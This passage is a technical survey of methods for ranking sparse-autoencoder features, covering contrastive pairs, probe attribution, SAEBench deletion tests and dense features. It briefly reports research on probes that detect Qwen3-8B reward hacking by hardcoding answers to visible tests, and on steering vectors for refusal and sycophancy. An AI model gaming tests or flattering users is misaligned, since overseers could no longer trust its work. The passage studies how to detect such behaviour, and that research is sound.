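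The cancellation is also not exact, because a feature's activation is a sum that the encoder cuts off at zero. Suppose the concept adds 3 to that sum. If the shared content alone puts the sum at 4, the activations with and without the concept are 7 and 4, and the difference is the full 3. If the shared content puts it at −2, the activations are 1 and 0, and the difference is only 1. At −5, both activations are zero and the feature seems irrelevant. Shared content can therefore hide the concept's effect, but it cannot create one if the concept has no effect on the sum. Pairs that cover many topics reduce the risk of missing a feature.

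The main drawback of contrastive pairs is the effort it takes to write them. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Component Analysis* that even human annotators find it hard to write texts that differ in only one concept.

### Searching for protein-coding DNA

Contrastive feature search ranks features by their mean difference on examples chosen to isolate a concept. The developers of Evo 2, a language model trained on DNA, used it to find features for coding regions, the stretches of DNA that encode proteins. Reading the passages on which a feature fires doesn't help much when they are long strings of the letters A, C, G and T, but biologists know where many of the coding regions are. The search therefore starts from the concept:

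1. Run the model on a stretch of DNA, for example 100,000 bases, and compute the feature activations at every base. This gives 100,000 lists of 32,768 numbers.
2. Average the lists over all bases in coding regions, and separately over all other bases.
3. Subtract the non-coding average from the coding average.
4. Rank the features by the result and keep the top ten or so.
5. Check how well these features detect coding regions, for example by their F1.

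Subtracting a feature's average on non-coding DNA from its average on coding DNA gives a low score to features that are about equally active on both. Suppose the sample comes from the bacterium *E. coli*. A feature for bacterial DNA might average 9.0 on coding bases and 9.1 on non-coding bases, while a feature for coding regions averages 4.0 and 0.2. The bacterial feature would rank higher by its average on coding bases alone, but after the subtraction it scores −0.1 and the coding feature scores 3.8.

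The subtraction removes the bacterial feature only because both classes come from the same organism, which makes this a matched-group design. If we compared coding regions from *E. coli* with non-coding regions from human DNA, the bacterial feature would come first again. Even within one organism, coding regions usually contain more of the bases G and C, so a feature that responds to high G and C content would also get a positive score. The F1 check would not detect this problem, because it uses the same labels. A better test would compare coding and non-coding stretches with the same share of G and C.

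### Requiring a difference in every subgroup

Another way to exclude unwanted features is to split the examples into subgroups and keep only the features that separate the classes in every subgroup. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Do I Know This Entity?* to find features that indicate whether a language model can recall facts about the person or thing a text mentions.

They collected about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs, and had the model complete facts about them, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the cases in between. The labels depend on the model, so a song labelled "known" for one model can be "unknown" for another. The team acknowledges that the labels are imperfect, since a model can guess a fact correctly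 or have learned facts that weren't tested.

They then recorded which features fired on the last token of each name. Their separation score s_i(g) is the frequency difference between known and unknown entities, computed separately for each type g, with the sign reversed in the search for unknown entities. For each feature they take the lowest of its four scores, and they select the feature for which this minimum is highest:

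$$i^{*} = \arg\max_i \, \min_g \, s_i(g)$$

Before this step they removed features that fire on more than 2% of random tokens, to keep only those that are specific to names.

Computing the score within each entity type already prevents features that only detect the type from scoring highly. Suppose the known entities were 80% cities and 20% songs, and the unknown ones were 20% cities and 80% songs. A feature that fires on every city and no song would have a frequency difference of 0.6 over the whole set, but zero within each type, because it fires equally often on known and unknown entities of the same type.

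Ranking features by their minimum score across entity types favours those that work for every type. A feature that scores 0.9 on players, films and songs but 0 on cities has an average of 0.68, which beats a feature that scores 0.6 on all four. Ranking by the minimum reverses that order. However, it also discards features that work for only one type. If the model had split "known entity" into a feature for known players, one for known films and so on, each would have a minimum near zero, and the search would miss them all.

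In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rose through the early layers and levelled off from around layer 9 of 26. The minimum across types followed the same pattern, so the most general features were in the middle layers. The team found the same in Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The selected features react to small changes. In the examples from Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-entity feature fires on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". These examples work as contrastive pairs, although they aren't called that, and they make it less likely that the features respond simply to basketball or to film titles.

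Another check used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Model | Known-entity feature fires | Unknown-entity feature fires |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The difference has the right sign in all three models. But in the two Gemma models, the unknown-entity feature missed almost half the songs. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, for example as names of older songs.

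The minimum does not protect against a confound that all subgroups share. Famous names are easier to predict than obscure ones, for cities and songs alike, so the features might only track how predictable a token was. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found correlations with predictability between −0.000 and 0.067, which they consider negligible. For the known-entity feature, a low correlation is weak evidence against the confound, because a feature that fires on only 0.6% of tokens can hardly correlate strongly with anything that varies across all tokens. At that rate, a correlation of 0.067 means that the tokens it fires on are more predictable than average by at least 0.8 standard deviations. The unknown-entity feature in the same model had a correlation of zero, so predictability explains it less well.

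The team used the same idea to look for signs of uncertainty in chat models just before they answer a question. This time they compared correct with incorrect answers and scored each feature by its minimum t-statistic (the mean difference divided by its standard error) across entity types. In Gemma 2B, the selected feature predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.73 on held-out questions. In ordinary text it fires on phrases such as "remains under investigation", so it seems to respond to missing information in general. A t-statistic is a questionable choice because it grows with the number of examples. If a feature separates two types of entity equally well but one type has four times as many questions, its t-statistic is twice as high for that type. The minimum therefore depends partly on which type has the fewest questions, a problem that a standardised difference would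 avoid.

### Encode first, then subtract

All of these methods encode each text and then compare the feature activations. An alternative is to subtract the model's own activation vectors first and run the difference through the encoder once. Researchers often have such a difference vector already, because adding it to the model's activations can steer the model towards a behaviour, and they want to know which features it consists of.

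The two orders do not give the same result. For one pair, they are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x^{+} + c_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x^{-} + c_i) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x^{+} - x^{-}) + c_i\big)$$

Suppose c_i is 5, and w_i · x is 10 on the positive text and 12 on the negative one. The feature's activations are 15 and 17, and subtracting them cancels c_i and gives −2. If we encode the difference vector instead, c_i is added to the difference and we get −2 + 5 = 3, so a feature that fires more on the negative text looks like part of the positive concept.

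Mayne and colleagues show that encoding a difference vector can give misleading results. They built one from 340 pairs about corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They encoded this vector and, for comparison, a vector of zeros, which contains no information. Four of the five strongest features were the same for both vectors. The strongest, feature 4888, had an activation of 95 on the corrigibility vector and 89 on the zeros.

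Difference vectors are much shorter than ordinary activations, so the constants c_i dominate the result. Scaling the vector up does not solve the problem. Gemma's activations have a component that is present on almost every text and points strongly away from feature 4888, and the encoder learned a large positive constant during training to compensate for it. Subtraction removes this component from the difference vector but leaves the constant in the encoder, and scaling can't restore the component.

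Encoders also can't output the negative coefficients that a difference vector needs for features that fire more strongly on the negative prompts. Of the features that fired on the corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were of this kind. The encoder sets their coefficients to zero or, worse, assigns them to the wrong feature. For example, feature 14004 fires mainly on the negative prompts, and its direction is nearly opposite to that of feature 3517 (cosine −0.82). A vector that points away from 14004 therefore points towards 3517, and the encoder marks 3517 as active even though it rarely fires on either kind of prompt.

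Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding each prompt separately and subtracting afterwards, which is contrastive feature search. The encoder then receives only the kind of vector it was trained on, and the differences can be negative. They left testing this for future work. The one disadvantage they expect is that each pair will contain errors from two reconstructions.

Another solution is to use the decoder directions without the encoder. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* uses gradient pursuit, which searches for a few decoder directions whose weighted sum approximates a steering vector. Two features were enough for a vector that controls refusals in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Encoding harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracting the average feature activations ranked the same two features highest. This is encouraging, but it is a single case. The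 search worked less well for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, and in two Gemma models it found no small set of features that reproduced the vector's effect.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use features to clean a difference vector rather than to read it. They encode each example, keep the k features with the largest absolute mean differences, set the others to zero, and rebuild the activations before subtracting. They also add the reconstruction error back, so the result is

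$$v_k = \sum_{i \in \text{top } k} (\bar{a}_i^{+} - \bar{a}_i^{-})\, d_i + (\bar{e}^{+} - \bar{e}^{-})$$

This is the original difference-of-means vector without the features that differ least between the classes. If those features are mostly noise, removing them should make the vector better at steering the model.

The evidence for that is mixed. The team tested six behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 prompts each, and measured how much steering increased the share of answers that showed the behaviour. The average increase was 20 percentage points with the unfiltered vector. Keeping only the top 1,000 features raised it to 23 points and beat the unfiltered vector on five of the six behaviours. Keeping the top 5,000 gave 19 points and beat it on only three. The paper compares the best of four values of k with the unfiltered vector, which favours the filter, and a two-point difference on one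 behaviour is a single prompt. Even if the filter helps, a list of 1,000 features is too long to identify the ones that carry the concept.

### Word pairs and the return of the classifier

Liu and colleagues also use contrastive pairs to grade whole dictionaries, comparing sparse autoencoders with their own method, concept component analysis. They argue that a language model's activations are approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of concepts, and they train an encoder without a ReLU to separate that mixture. They test it on 27 concepts from an existing set of analogies, each with 4 to 228 word pairs, such as "accept" and "accepts", "actor" and "actress", or "Austria" and "Vienna".

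They later added 23 concepts with 50 pairs each. Only the intended concept is supposed to change within a pair, but this is hard to achieve. One pair for real and fictional things is "doctor" and "wizard", and one for toxicity and politeness is "idiot" and "friend". A feature for medicine would also separate the first pair, and a feature for friendship would separate the second. These unintended differences average out only if they vary from pair to pair, as the answer letters do in the multiple-choice questions.

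One of their measures uses only the pairs. They take the 32 features that differ most between the two words in each pair, rank them by activation for each word, and count how many change rank substantially. They consider a low count better, because a change in one concept should not affect many features. Their method had lower counts than the sparse autoencoders. But a feature that switches from zero to active usually moves far up the ranking, even if it is the right feature, so the measure may simply penalize sparsity.

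Their main measure depends on trained classifiers. For each concept, they fit a logistic regression to the model's activations on the word pairs and record its logit for every word. They correlate these logits with the exponential of each feature's activation, then assign a different feature to each concept so that the correlations are as high as possible overall. On Pythia 2.8B, the average correlation was 0.81 for the best version of their method and between 0.70 and 0.76 for three types of sparse autoencoder.

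The measure uses a classifier because, according to the paper's theory, the classifier's output estimates the log-probability of the concept, which is what a good feature should contain. A feature's score therefore depends on how well it matches the classifier's output, and only indirectly on how well it separates the words. Most of the 27 concepts have only 100 words, so the classifier can easily rely on accidental properties of those words, and a feature that shares those properties would score higher as a result. Correlating each feature directly with the labels would not require a classifier.

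## How does attribution with a trained probe differ?

To find out which features a trained probe relies on, we can use the probe's own weights. In their work on erasing concepts, Karvonen and colleagues multiply two numbers for each feature:

$$I_i = (w \cdot d_i)(\bar{a}_i^{+} - \bar{a}_i^{-})$$

Here w is the probe's weight vector (written P in the paper). Since the activation vector x contains the term a_i d_i, feature i adds a_i(w · d_i) to the probe's score, w · x + c. The score therefore rises by w · d_i, called the alignment, when the feature's activation rises by 1. Multiplying the alignment by the mean difference gives the feature's contribution to the gap between the probe's average scores on the two classes.

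Here are five invented features and a probe for toxicity:

| Feature for | Alignment | Mean difference | Probe attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Polite phrases | −0.8 | −1.5 | 1.2 |
| Football | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Something present in every comment | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A slur that occurs in none of the texts | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking by alignment would put the slur feature first, and ranking by mean difference would put the football feature first, while probe attribution puts the insult feature first. The football feature ranks low only because this probe doesn't use football. If the toxic comments came from a football forum and the other comments did not, a probe trained on that data would probably learn to use football too.

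Karvonen and colleagues include the mean difference to filter out features that fire equally often on both classes. But the mean difference compares average activations, so a feature that fires on every text still passes the filter if it fires more strongly on the positives.

The feature for polite phrases has a positive score because both of its factors are negative. It fires on harmless comments and lowers the probe's score on them, which widens the gap between toxic and harmless comments. A high attribution therefore doesn't mean a feature responds to the concept. A feature for toxicity itself must have two positive factors.

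Unlike the mean difference, probe attribution needs no correction for the length of the decoder direction. It also takes little compute if the probe and the autoencoder use the same layer. If the probe reads a later layer, the alignment has to be approximated with gradients, which takes extra passes through the model.

### Grading dictionaries by deleting features

Karvonen and colleagues designed the score for two tests of how well a dictionary separates concepts. Spurious correlation removal automates a method by Marks and colleagues called SHIFT, in which a person looks through the features that influence a classifier and deletes those that seem irrelevant to its task. The automated version works like this:

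1. Take texts with two labels, such as biographies labelled by profession and gender. Make a biased set with only male professors and female nurses, and a balanced set with all four combinations.
2. Train a probe on the biased set. It can use profession, gender or both.
3. Train another probe to predict gender alone, and rank the features by the absolute value of their attribution to it.
4. Set the activations of the top features to zero.
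5. Without retraining the biased probe, measure how accurately it now predicts profession on the balanced set.

The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the deletion recovers:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

A_ideal is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. In the small model Pythia-70M, the biased probe identified professors and nurses with 72% accuracy. With the best dictionary, deleting gender features raised the probe's accuracy on profession to 91% and lowered its accuracy on gender from 77% to 52%. If A_ideal were 95%, the score would be (0.91 − 0.72)/(0.95 − 0.72), or 0.83.

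A variant closer to SHIFT ranks features by their attribution to the biased probe itself. A language model then reads examples for each feature and selects only the features unrelated to profession for deletion. The scores with and without this filtering step correlated at 0.81.

Targeted probe perturbation doesn't need a second label. It uses texts divided into several classes, such as professions, and one probe per class. For each class i, we delete the features with the highest attribution to that class's probe and measure the accuracy of every probe again. Writing A_j for the original accuracy of probe j and A_{i,j} for its accuracy after deleting the features for class i, the score is

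$$S = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes this version. If deleting the nurse features lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the other probes' by 2, the nurse class contributes 0.23 to the score. A high score means the classes depend on different features.

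Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) adopted both tests in *SAEBench*, a benchmark of eight measures that they ran on more than 200 sparse autoencoders. They deleted between 5 and 500 features and focused on 20, few enough for a person to inspect. After the deletion, they added the original reconstruction error back so that only the chosen features changed. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together, did best on both tests in the usual range of sparsity. Most other designs did worse at removing spurious correlations as their dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. The team suspects feature splitting, because deleting 20 features removes less of a concept such as gender when it is spread over more features. The decline persisted when they deleted more features, so the number deleted doesn't explain it alone.

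The tests may not be reliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran them five times on the same dictionary with different random seeds. With ten deleted features, targeted probe perturbation gave an average score of 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so much of the difference between two dictionaries could be noise. Chanin also trained autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. With ten features, spurious correlation removal scored 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries above one with exactly the right features. With 500 features, better dictionaries tended to score worse. Chanin recommends against using either test to compare dictionaries.

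In another experiment, Chanin shuffled the decoder so that each feature kept its activations but got another feature's direction. The score for spurious correlation removal fell from 0.208 to −0.002. The score for sparse probing, which selects features by mean difference and trains a classifier on their activations, barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857. This makes sense because the mean difference doesn't use the decoder, so it can't detect a wrong direction. But the shuffle affects both the deletion and any ranking that uses decoder directions, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the drop in the removal score.

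Descriptions of the selection step for spurious correlation removal differ. Chanin describes ranking features by mean activation difference, whereas Karvonen and colleagues in 2024 and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* describe attribution to a probe for the spurious label. Anyone who reuses the benchmark should check which method the code applies.

Neither test shows that probe attribution finds better features than the mean difference. SAEBench uses the mean difference for sparse probing and probe attribution for the two deletion tests, so it doesn't compare them on the same task. A comparison using targeted probe perturbation would also be biased toward probe attribution, because it measures damage to the same probe whose weights were used to rank the features.

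### Weights without activations

Some researchers leave out the mean difference and rank features by the absolute alignment |w · d_i|. This requires only the probe and the dictionary, not the labelled texts. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find features that a truth probe reads. The drawback is that a feature can rank first without affecting the probe's score on any of the texts, as the slur does in the invented example.

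A different approach is to train a classifier on the feature activations themselves:

$$\hat{y} = g\Big(\sum_i \beta_i a_i + c\Big)$$

and to rank the features by their coefficients β_i. A probe on the model's activations also gives each feature a coefficient, namely w · d_i, but all of these depend on one vector w. In Gemma 2 2B, w has 2,304 numbers. A classifier on a dictionary of 65,000 features can choose each of the 65,000 coefficients separately.

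With so much freedom, the classifier needs a penalty to keep it from fitting chance patterns in the training texts. An L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, selects features by setting most coefficients to exactly zero. In Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, a classifier for the sentiment of film reviews kept about 1,400 of 32,768 features. Xie and Al-Moubayed had to fix the random seed because the set of features it kept otherwise changed from one fit to the next.

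Coefficients also don't account for how much a feature's activation varies. A feature that never exceeds 0.1 needs a coefficient 100 times as large as that of a feature that reaches 10 to have the same effect. Multiplying each coefficient by the mean difference corrects for this and gives the same kind of score as probe attribution.

### What does the probe add?

The difference-of-means vector v is a sum of decoder directions weighted by the mean differences, plus an error term. Taking the dot product with w gives

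$$w \cdot v = \sum_i (w \cdot d_i)\,\Delta_i + w \cdot (\bar{e}^{+} - \bar{e}^{-})$$

where Δ_i is the mean difference. The left side is the gap between the probe's average scores on positives and negatives. Probe attribution divides this gap among the features, except for the part that comes from the error. As before, this doesn't hold for maximum pooling.

The error term can be large. Tiwari and colleagues examined a probe that detects when Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, cheats by writing code that hardcodes the answers to visible tests. The features accounted for only 1.00 of the probe's 3.84 margin on the original activations, and the error accounted for the other 2.84, so no ranking of these features could explain most of what the probe does. Deleting the features most aligned with the probe flipped about a third of its predictions on the reconstruction, but almost none on the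 original activations.

To see what the probe contributes beyond the mean differences, suppose that the reconstruction is exact and the decoder directions are orthonormal, meaning that they all have length one and are perpendicular to each other. First use the difference-of-means vector as the probe. Then w = v, the alignment w · d_i is just Δ_i, and

$$I_i = \Delta_i^2$$

This gives the same order as the absolute mean difference. Multiplying by the probe's weights has added nothing.

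A linear discriminant is a trained probe that also takes into account how much the activations vary within each class. Its weights are w = S⁻¹v, where S is the pooled within-class covariance matrix. If the features are uncorrelated within the classes, the alignment becomes Δ_i/s_i², where s_i is the pooled standard deviation of feature i, and

$$I_i = \frac{\Delta_i^2}{s_i^2} = (d_i^{\text{std}})^2$$

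This is the squared standardised difference. It puts the features in the same order as the absolute standardised difference, which needs no probe.

Features A, B and C from the earlier toxicity example, of which B fires on every comment, show how much depends on the choice of w. If we treat them as uncorrelated, their attributions are:

| Probe weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.69 | 4.00 | 0.25 |
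| Linear discriminant | 3.28 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

A probe can improve on a ranking by mean difference just because it accounts for how much each feature varies. A standardised difference does the same with one division per feature. Comparing probe attribution only with the raw mean difference would therefore credit the probe with an improvement that doesn't require one.

The decoder directions of a real dictionary can't all be perpendicular. In Gemma 2 2B, at most 2,304 of them could be. Where they overlap, the alignment of one feature includes part of the mean difference of others, even if w is the untrained vector v:

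$$v \cdot d_i = \Delta_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \Delta_j\,(d_j \cdot d_i)$$

Suppose two features for insults have mean differences of 2 and 0.5, and their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.8. The weaker feature's alignment is 0.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.1, so its attribution is 0.5 × 2.1 = 1.05, compared with 0.25 if the directions were perpendicular. This increase could help find the pieces of a split concept if they point in similar directions, but it comes from the decoder and requires no trained classifier.

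Training adds only information about how features vary together, along with the effects of the training data, the penalty and the other settings. Logistic regression, the most common kind of probe, learns roughly the same weights as a linear discriminant when both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. Sparse features are far from normal, so this result is only a rough guide for them.

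### Two correlated features are enough to change the ranking

Take three invented features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within both classes and with perpendicular decoder directions. The features for insults and informal language have a correlation of 0.8 within each class, because the insult feature also fires on informal harmless comments. The feature for threats is uncorrelated with both. For the two correlated features, the discriminant's alignments are

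$$w \cdot d_1 = \frac{\Delta_1 - \rho\,\Delta_2}{1 - \rho^2}, \qquad w \cdot d_2 = \frac{\Delta_2 - \rho\,\Delta_1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation. With mean differences of 1.0 for insults and 0.6 for informal language, the alignments are 1.44 and −0.56:

| Feature for | Standardised difference | Its square | Probe attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Insults | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
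| Informal language | 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.33 |

With a trained probe, insults now rank above threats. Informal language has a negative attribution even though it is more common in toxic comments. It makes the insult feature fire when there is no insult, and the probe corrects for this by subtracting the informal language feature.

The right ranking depends on the question. If we want to know which features are more active on toxic comments, informal language belongs on the list. If we want to combine features into a detector, the probe's weights are more useful, since they show how much each feature adds to the others. But probe attribution isn't an exact measure of this either, because it depends only on the gap between the average scores and not on the noise.

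In a probe that uses only insults and informal language, the gap is 1.44 − 0.33 = 1.11. Deleting the informal-language feature would widen the gap to 1.44, but it would also raise the standard deviation of the probe's scores from 1.05 to 1.44. The separation between the classes would fall from 1.05 standard deviations to 1.00, so the feature helps the probe slightly despite its negative attribution.

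### Duplicates and noise cancellers

Suppose two features fire on exactly the same texts, but one always fires 5% more strongly. They have the same standardised difference, so they rank next to each other by that measure. A classifier trained on the features with an L1 penalty will give all the weight to the stronger one and none to the other, because it can make the same predictions with a smaller coefficient. Someone who reads the coefficients as a list of relevant features would miss the weaker feature, although it separates the classes equally well.

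An L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, divides the weight about equally between two nearly identical features. Both stay in the ranking, but lower, because each has about half the coefficient it would have alone. Ten copies would each get about a tenth. A concept that the dictionary represents many times could therefore look less important than a concept with a single feature.

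The opposite mistake is to select a feature that is unrelated to the label. Suppose the feature for informal language is equally common in both classes, so its mean difference is 0, but has a correlation of 0.8 with the insult feature. The discriminant gives the insult feature an alignment of 2.78 and the informal-language feature one of −2.22. This is a sensible detector because subtracting informal language removes most of the noise in the insult feature, which increases the separation from 1.00 to 1.67 standard deviations. But ranking by absolute weight puts informal language just behind insults, even though it doesn't help detect toxicity by itself.

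Haufe and colleagues described this problem in 2014 for classifiers trained on recordings of brain activity. A large weight on a sensor didn't necessarily mean that the sensor picked up the activity of interest, since the classifier could be using it to cancel noise in other sensors. They proposed multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. For a linear discriminant, this gives back the difference of means, because S multiplied by S⁻¹v is v, and we could have calculated that difference without training the probe. In the example, the correction turns the weights of 2.78 and −2.22 into 1 and 0, the two mean differences.

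Probe attribution gives a pure noise canceller a score of zero, since its mean difference is zero and so the product is too. But the canceller still affects the attributions of other features. In this example, the insult feature's attribution is 2.78, but it would be 1 if the classifier couldn't use the informal language feature.

These effects also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the concept. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes for truth with different penalties, then compared the 30 features with the largest weights in each probe to the top 30 from a probe trained without a penalty. Based on their published overlaps, the two lists shared 23 features when the penalty was weak, 18 when it was stronger and only 4 when it was strongest. The probes all had a training accuracy between 98% and 100%, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one list over another.

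Even the batch size, the number of examples the probe sees in each training step, can affect what the probe learns. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a probe on male professors and female nurses in Gemma 2 2B with large batches, it mostly ignored gender, predicting it with less than 55% accuracy on the balanced set. With smaller batches, it used both gender and profession. In Pythia-70M, the probe relied mostly on gender. A feature for women could therefore have a high or low attribution depending on the training settings, even if its mean difference stayed the same.

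### A probe for truth and the model's own answers

Tiwari and colleagues asked whether the features a probe uses also determine the model's answers. They told an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly when judging whether factual statements were true or false. The statements covered six topics, such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, each in affirmative and negated form. The team took activations from layer 20 at the last token of the prompt and used a dictionary of 16,384 features.

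The features with the largest weights in a logistic-regression probe depended strongly on the penalty, so the main experiment instead used the truth direction from a regression of the activations on two labels, whether the statement is true and whether it is negated. This direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. It is proportional to the difference of means if true and false statements are equally common among negated and non-negated statements. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of ignoring activations than about the effect of training a classifier.

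They ranked the features by absolute alignment with this direction, and separately by the gradient of the model's answer. The gradient measures how much a small change in a feature would change the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance, so the overlap is real but small. Neither ranking depends on how strongly a feature fires, so both can include features that are nearly inactive on these statements.

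The team then deleted sets of 16 features and counted how often the model's answer changed. They compared features that ranked high on both lists, features with the highest alignment or gradient, and random features. They also trained a mask to find a small set of features that reproduces the probe's scores. The mask accounts for activations because each feature's contribution to the probe's score is its activation times its alignment.

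| Set of 16 features | Changed answers | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest alignment | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The shift is relative to the size of the probe's original score. The model always answered "True" or "False", so broken output didn't cause the changes. The changes did not make the model more truthful. In one test with the features high on both lists, 86 of 90 changes went from "True" to "False".

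The mask's 16 features changed even the probe's own score more than twice as much as the 16 features with the highest alignment, and they changed almost three times as many answers. Only three features were in both sets. In a separate test, removing the whole truth direction from the activations changed 18.1% of the answers, only slightly more than the mask's 16 features did. These results are good evidence against ranking features by weights alone, though they come from one layer of one model.

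The study shows that activations add something to a probe's weights. It didn't test activation differences alone, so it is not evidence against them and doesn't show whether the weights add anything to them. An obvious test would compare the 16 features with the largest standardised differences between true and false statements with the 16 that have the highest probe attribution. If both sets changed the answers as often as the mask's features, neither the mask nor a trained probe would be necessary. If only the probe attribution set did, the decoder directions or the correlations would have to matter.

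### A comparison on film reviews

Xie and Al-Moubayed tested several attribution methods on the sentiment of film reviews, using a dictionary for layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, an older model with 124 million parameters. They trained two classifiers on the feature activations at the last token: the linear classifier with the L1 penalty and a small neural network with one hidden layer. The neural network used only the 116 features that had a non-zero coefficient in the linear classifier and fired on at least 5% of the reviews.

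They then measured each feature's importance to these classifiers in several ways. SHAP averages how much each feature adds to a prediction over all the orders in which the features could be added. Integrated gradients sums the effects of small changes along a path from a baseline to the actual activations. Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the actual activations, multiplied by their difference from the baseline.

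For the neural network, these three methods agreed moderately or strongly with each other, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80, but their correlations with the network's weights were only 0.004 to 0.037. Each feature has 32 weights, one for each hidden unit, and the comparison uses the length of that weight vector. This length has no sign and ignores what the network does with the hidden units afterwards. These low correlations are therefore weak evidence about w · d_i or the coefficients of a linear classifier.

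For the linear classifier, SHAP and the two gradient methods give exactly the same score:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i\,(\bar{a}_i^{\text{test}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{background}})$$

This resembles probe attribution, except that the difference in brackets is between 2,000 test reviews and 100 background reviews, both drawn at random from the same dataset, rather than between positive and negative reviews. With enough reviews, that difference would be zero. The average score is therefore the coefficient multiplied by sampling error, and its sign is essentially random.

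The results fit this explanation. The team increased each of the 116 features in turn and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The linear classifier's coefficients predicted the direction of the change fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.41, while the average SHAP scores didn't (−0.05). The SHAP scores were better at predicting the size of the change (0.26 compared with 0.10), possibly because the size of the sampling error depends on how much a feature varies, which is useful information even when the sign is not. None of these correlations is secure. When the team repeated the test with ten random sets of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests, although sets that small would reveal only strong effects.

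They also tried the methods on 200 pairs of sentences that differ in sentiment. They made half the pairs by deleting the only sentiment word and the other half by adding a short clause such as "it was wonderful". The task was to tell apart the features whose activation changed and randomly chosen features. For added clauses, SHAP reached an AUROC of 0.79 and the linear coefficients 0.61. For deleted words, both were close to chance, at 0.52 and 0.50.

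This test can't compare probes with activation differences because it uses activation differences to define the right answer, so a ranking by the absolute change within each pair would automatically be perfect. Xie and Al-Moubayed included a ranking by the mean difference between positive and negative reviews, but only in an experiment that steers the model with several features at once. Their feature-by-feature tests don't show whether that ranking would have predicted the effects better than the classifier's coefficients.

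## How do firing frequency and the number of candidates distort the ranking?

A feature can have a higher average activation on the positives because it fires on more of them, or because it fires more strongly when it does. Let p₊ and p₋ be its firing frequencies on the two classes, and m₊ and m₋ its mean strengths on the texts where it fires. The average activation is p times m, so the mean difference splits exactly into two parts:

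$$\Delta = p_+ m_+ - p_- m_- = (p_+ - p_-)\,\frac{m_+ + m_-}{2} + (p_+ + p_-)\,\frac{m_+ - m_-}{2}$$

The first part comes from frequency and the second from strength. In the toxicity example, feature A always fires at the same strength, so its whole difference of 1.3 comes from frequency. Feature B fires on every comment, so its whole difference of 2.0 comes from strength. Feature C never fires on a harmless comment, so m₋ is undefined. Setting it equal to m₊ assigns the whole difference to frequency.

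The strength part multiplies the change in strength by the average firing frequency, so it equals the full change for a feature that fires on every text and a fiftieth of the change for one that fires on 2% of texts. B's activation rises by only 11%, from 18 to 20, but a feature that fires on a tenth of the toxic comments and no harmless ones would need a strength of 20 to match B's score.

A frequency difference scores each feature by p₊ − p₋ alone, which is zero for B. Zero is the right score if B's shift in strength is a side effect of something like text length, but the wrong one if B expresses toxicity through how strongly it fires.

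### What do dense features represent?

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. The density seems to come from the model itself, although some researchers had suspected that these features were by-products of training. The team removed the directions of the dense features in layer 25 from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features didn't have this effect.

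Many dense features form pairs with nearly opposite directions. Feature activations can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two features to represent both directions along one line. If a label shifts the model's activations along that line, one feature in the pair gets a positive score and the other a negative one. It would make sense to subtract one feature's activation from the other's and score the difference.

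Some features track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. Some in the early layers separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from other words. In layer 25, one pair of features correlates strongly with the model's uncertainty about the next word, and other features promote words that begin with a particular letter. Some pairs in the middle layers seem to follow whatever the current text is about, so the same feature can be associated with casinos in one text and healthcare in another.

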